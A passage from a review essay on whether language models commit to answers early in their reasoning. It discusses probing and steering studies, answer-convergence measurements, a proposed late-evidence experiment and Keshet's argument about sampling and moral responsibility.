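The last column is evidence against calling the early answer a commitment. The probes predicted answers about anachronisms almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning overturned more than half of those answers in every model. An answer's predictability is therefore a poor guide to how well it withstands misleading reasoning. The researchers describe the answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can override them.

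Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering in random directions. Random steering also had a considerable effect, because large pushes reduced the models to something like guessing. When steered to a wrong answer, some models invented a premise to support it, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others reasoned correctly and then contradicted themselves. One noted that limes were the cheapest fruit but concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

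Cox and colleagues argue that contradictions like this show that steering doesn't work only by changing the reasoning. But they acknowledge that they steered at every token after the prompt, including those that gave the answer, so the vector may have changed the answer at the last moment. When they tried the method on GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason, the early probe did well only on anachronisms, and steering hardly beat the random pushes on any task.

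They conclude that the probes find general concepts relevant to the task, and doubt that the probes found a feature that means "my answer is A". The words in the models' vocabularies nearest to the probes' directions included "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social acceptability. They think it reasonable to call such a concept a pre-committed answer if it is active and a human observer could infer the answer from it.

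That is a loose use of "committed". A model that has registered an iPhone at Iwo Jima as impossible has registered a reason for its answer, which is different from having settled on what to say, even though someone who knows the model has registered this can guess the answer.

### When the answer stops changing

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's answer through its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and making the model answer at once. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

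The averages hide large differences between tasks, and "decide early" describes choosing a tool much better than it describes solving mathematics problems. When Qwen3-4B had to pick one tool from a set, its forced answer never changed in 98.8% of cases, ignoring brief reversals. The figure was 67% for multiple-choice questions, 63% for writing search queries and only 23.5% for mathematics problems with numerical answers.

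Experiments on other models show similar differences between tasks. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) found that one model typically needed almost no reasoning to settle on its final answer to factual questions. It typically needed about 80% of its reasoning on two sets of mathematics problems, and about 90% on the hardest science and mathematics questions. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped small models partway through school mathematics problems. The models answered 2% of the problems correctly after one step and 56% after the full reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can act or abstain, and found that the decision became readable late in the reasoning, not gradually.

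Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied mainly cases where the reasoning clearly affected the answer. They made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning and recorded its confidence in that answer. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence that produced the largest rise the commitment boundary. It often came after 13 to 23% of the reasoning in one model, and after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

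Forcing a model to answer early reveals only which option is ahead, and that option can still lose, as in an interrupted drift-diffusion process. Researchers can identify the last change of answer only after the run ends, and an answer that didn't change again may still have been open to change. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the point when the model's own probabilities for the possible answers become stable before it states one. This definition is precise and useful, but it is weaker than the one applied to the rats because it doesn't require the answer to withstand new evidence.

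### Three readings of an early signal

An early signal that predicts a choice could be a decision, in which case the reasoning text only elaborates on it. It could be a tendency toward one choice that the reasoning can still reverse. Or it could be a feature of the question, such as whether any tool fits the request, which predicts the choice because the model will rely on it when choosing.

Steering can't distinguish a model's decision to call a tool from its judgment that a tool fits the request. Steering the model toward that judgment should produce more tool calls, whether or not the model has decided anything. Similarly, making someone believe that it is raining would make them more likely to take an umbrella, but that belief isn't the same as a decision to take one.

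The feature reading is plausible for tool calls because, given how researchers built the BFCL set, a probe could score well on it just by detecting whether a tool fits. The words that Cox and colleagues found in their probes' directions also support this reading.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) presents evidence that probes do not merely recognise the correct answer, at least when they read activity during the reasoning. On 102 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. A misleading feature of the question could still explain this result by leading the probe and the model to the same mistake.

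Their main experiment suggests that when a probe finds a signal during the reasoning, it may be detecting the next word. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its activity just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, but another identified the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, barely above chance. When they replaced this activity with activity from just before the mention of a different candidate, the model named that different candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. Activity can therefore encode a candidate and control what the model writes next without representing the model's choice of answer.

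The result was reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about the multiple-choice questions. The final answer was easier to read with a probe than the next option the model would mention, and it was readable before the model had referred to any option. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe between the two experiments, so they can't say which change caused the reversal.

In one experiment, reasoning may also have overturned a model's initial tendency. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that a user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo examined six of the runs in which it recommended driving. In five of them, a second language model trained to interpret activations decoded "walk" from Qwen3-8B's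 activations just before the recommendation. This interpreter usually produced "drive" on unrelated texts, so it wasn't simply biased towards "walk". Six runs on one question are very little evidence, but the results are what one would expect if the model tended towards walking and its reasoning occasionally changed the outcome.

Before a language model answers a question, it is best described as having a tendency towards an answer. Misleading reasoning overturns many of the answers that probes predict, so most of them can't be decisions in any strong sense. The tendency probably arises because the model represents some feature of the question that makes one answer more likely.

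Tool choices are harder to classify because they rarely change. The model may commit to them early, or the requests may be easy. A person asked to add 2 and 2 would also give the same answer no matter how often someone interrupted, but would change it if they learned that the second number was 3.

### Adding evidence after the supposed commitment

Luo and colleagues tested whether clicks still affected a rat's choice after the rat seemed to have committed to it. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model.

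Suppose a model has to judge which of two companies caused a leak. It reads seven equally reliable reports, four blaming the first company and three blaming the second. While it reasons, researchers copy the run at many points and force an answer from each copy to find the point after which the first company is always the leading answer. They then insert two new reports blaming the second company, before that point in some copies and after it in others, so that five reports blame the second company and four blame the first.

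If the model has committed, late reports should have little or no effect, although the same reports would have changed its answer earlier. If it has only a tendency, late reports should still change many answers. If the early signal reflects the question as first asked, the answer should follow the new count, and the old signal should stop predicting it. Some copies should receive neutral text of the same length, because any interruption might affect the answer. The researchers should also ask the model afterwards what the new reports said, to check that it processed them.

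The test would be cleaner in language models than it was in rats, because researchers can rerun a model from an earlier point, which they can't do with a rat. They can locate the moment of commitment in some copies of a run and add evidence in others, so their estimate of that moment won't depend on how the model treats late evidence, as it partly did with the rats.

The closest existing experiment is in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025), which stopped models between 10% and 90% of the way through their reasoning and inserted a correction to the problem. In one programming task, the correction changed the lowest score a jury could give from 0 to 1. The correct solution always depended on the new information. Accuracy fell by as much as 60% when the correction came late.

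Many of the failures came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which a model questions whether the correction is genuine and continues with the original problem. They then added a short passage in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This eliminated self-doubt on two sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on harder ones. On the easier problems, then, the models could still change their answer late in the reasoning, and they failed because they didn't trust the new information, not because they had committed to their earlier reasoning. Late corrections may also cause more errors simply because they leave the model with more work to redo.

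Scalena and colleagues tested their commitment boundary by altering the reasoning text instead of adding evidence. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they deleted everything after the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in 61%. The text before the boundary matters more, but the later text still has some influence. When they changed half of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, 28% of the answers changed. They therefore go too far in calling the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no influence on the answer.

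*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) describes a test that gives diffusion language models real new evidence at step 20 of the 32 in which they fill in a response. The paper points out that a model may fail to use this evidence even when its answer is still open. That is a good reason to compare early evidence with late evidence, because a model that uses neither hasn't shown any commitment. Unlike the rat experiment, none of these experiments timed new evidence to a measured point of commitment.

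### What the sampler adds

Even a perfect account of the network's activity might not explain why a model called a tool on a particular occasion, because the sampler's random draws also affect the outcome. Before the reasoning begins, the network's activity is the same every time it receives the same request, apart from small numerical differences, so it can't be used to predict which runs will end in a tool call. If a request leads to a tool call in 70% of runs, the early activity can contain at most a tendency of that strength, not a decision to call the tool. The sampler's draws then determine which runs end in a call.

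The early probes' AUROC scores above 0.95 suggest that the choice seldom varied between runs of the same request. If half of the requests led to a tool call in 90% of runs and the other half in 10%, even a perfect reading of the early activity would score only 0.90. The test with the unrelated steering vector also supports this, since a model whose choice often depended on chance would sometimes have changed its choice under any steering.

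Researchers can also replay a run, changing only one of its random draws. If the model makes the same tool call across many different values of that draw, the choice doesn't depend on the draw. But if changing the draw turns a tool call into a refusal, it is misleading to say the network had already chosen before that draw.

### Keshet's argument about sampling

Keshet argues that language models don't choose in the sense that matters for moral responsibility. In his view, only an agent whose actions express commitments can be responsible for them. Such an agent must have mental states that mean something to the agent itself, not only to observers, and be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet identifies this kind of agency with the free will that responsibility requires. He argues that transformer-based models lack both capacities, so they aren't responsible for anything.

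Keshet supports the claim about transformers by arguing that sampling an answer at random doesn't involve weighing the alternatives or endorsing one of them, though giving different answers on different runs may resemble choosing. He says the same of models that write reasoning text or compare several solutions. They produce the intermediate steps in the same way, and usually select among them by likelihood, consistency or an external score.

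Keshet answers four objections:

- **The intentional stance.** Keshet replies to Dennett that a useful way of predicting a system doesn't establish that its states mean anything to it.
- **Functionalism.** A functionalist says that anything with the right causal organisation has the corresponding mental states. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs isn't enough. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because functionalists usually care about what happens between input and output as well.
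- **Compatibilism.** A compatibilist says that a choice can be free even if earlier causes determined it, provided that it responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this, but denies that language models recognise or evaluate reasons.
- **Moral reasoning.** Language models can produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, without treating either view as binding. People do this too, though we can ask them to reconcile the two.

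His reply to the compatibilist makes sampling less important than the title of his paper suggests. If a choice can be free without being random, a lack of randomness doesn't rule out a free choice. He is right that randomness doesn't turn an output into a choice, but that doesn't mean randomness prevents one. Neurons are noisy too, and Shadlen and Roskies see that noise as a reason agents need policies of their own.

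Keshet lists greedy decoding among the sampling strategies, but it involves no random draw. The complaint about randomness therefore doesn't apply to it, and his case has to rest on the claims about meaning, ownership and reasons. Greedy decoding also gives defenders of language models little support. It produces the same result every time even if the network assigns two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, so its consistency doesn't show that the network gave one option a much higher probability.

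Choices that stay the same under random sampling are a better counterexample. Jo ran the car-wash question 200 times with random sampling and ten times with greedy decoding. The model recommended walking in 184 of the sampled runs and all ten greedy runs. Sampling could vary the wording but rarely changed the recommendation, so the recommendation came mainly from how the network responded to the question.

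This answers the objection about randomness but does not show that the model responds to reasons. In one version of the experiment, the prompt included the fact that the car was parked in the user's driveway, which should have led the model to recommend driving. The model still recommended walking in 85 to 100% of runs.
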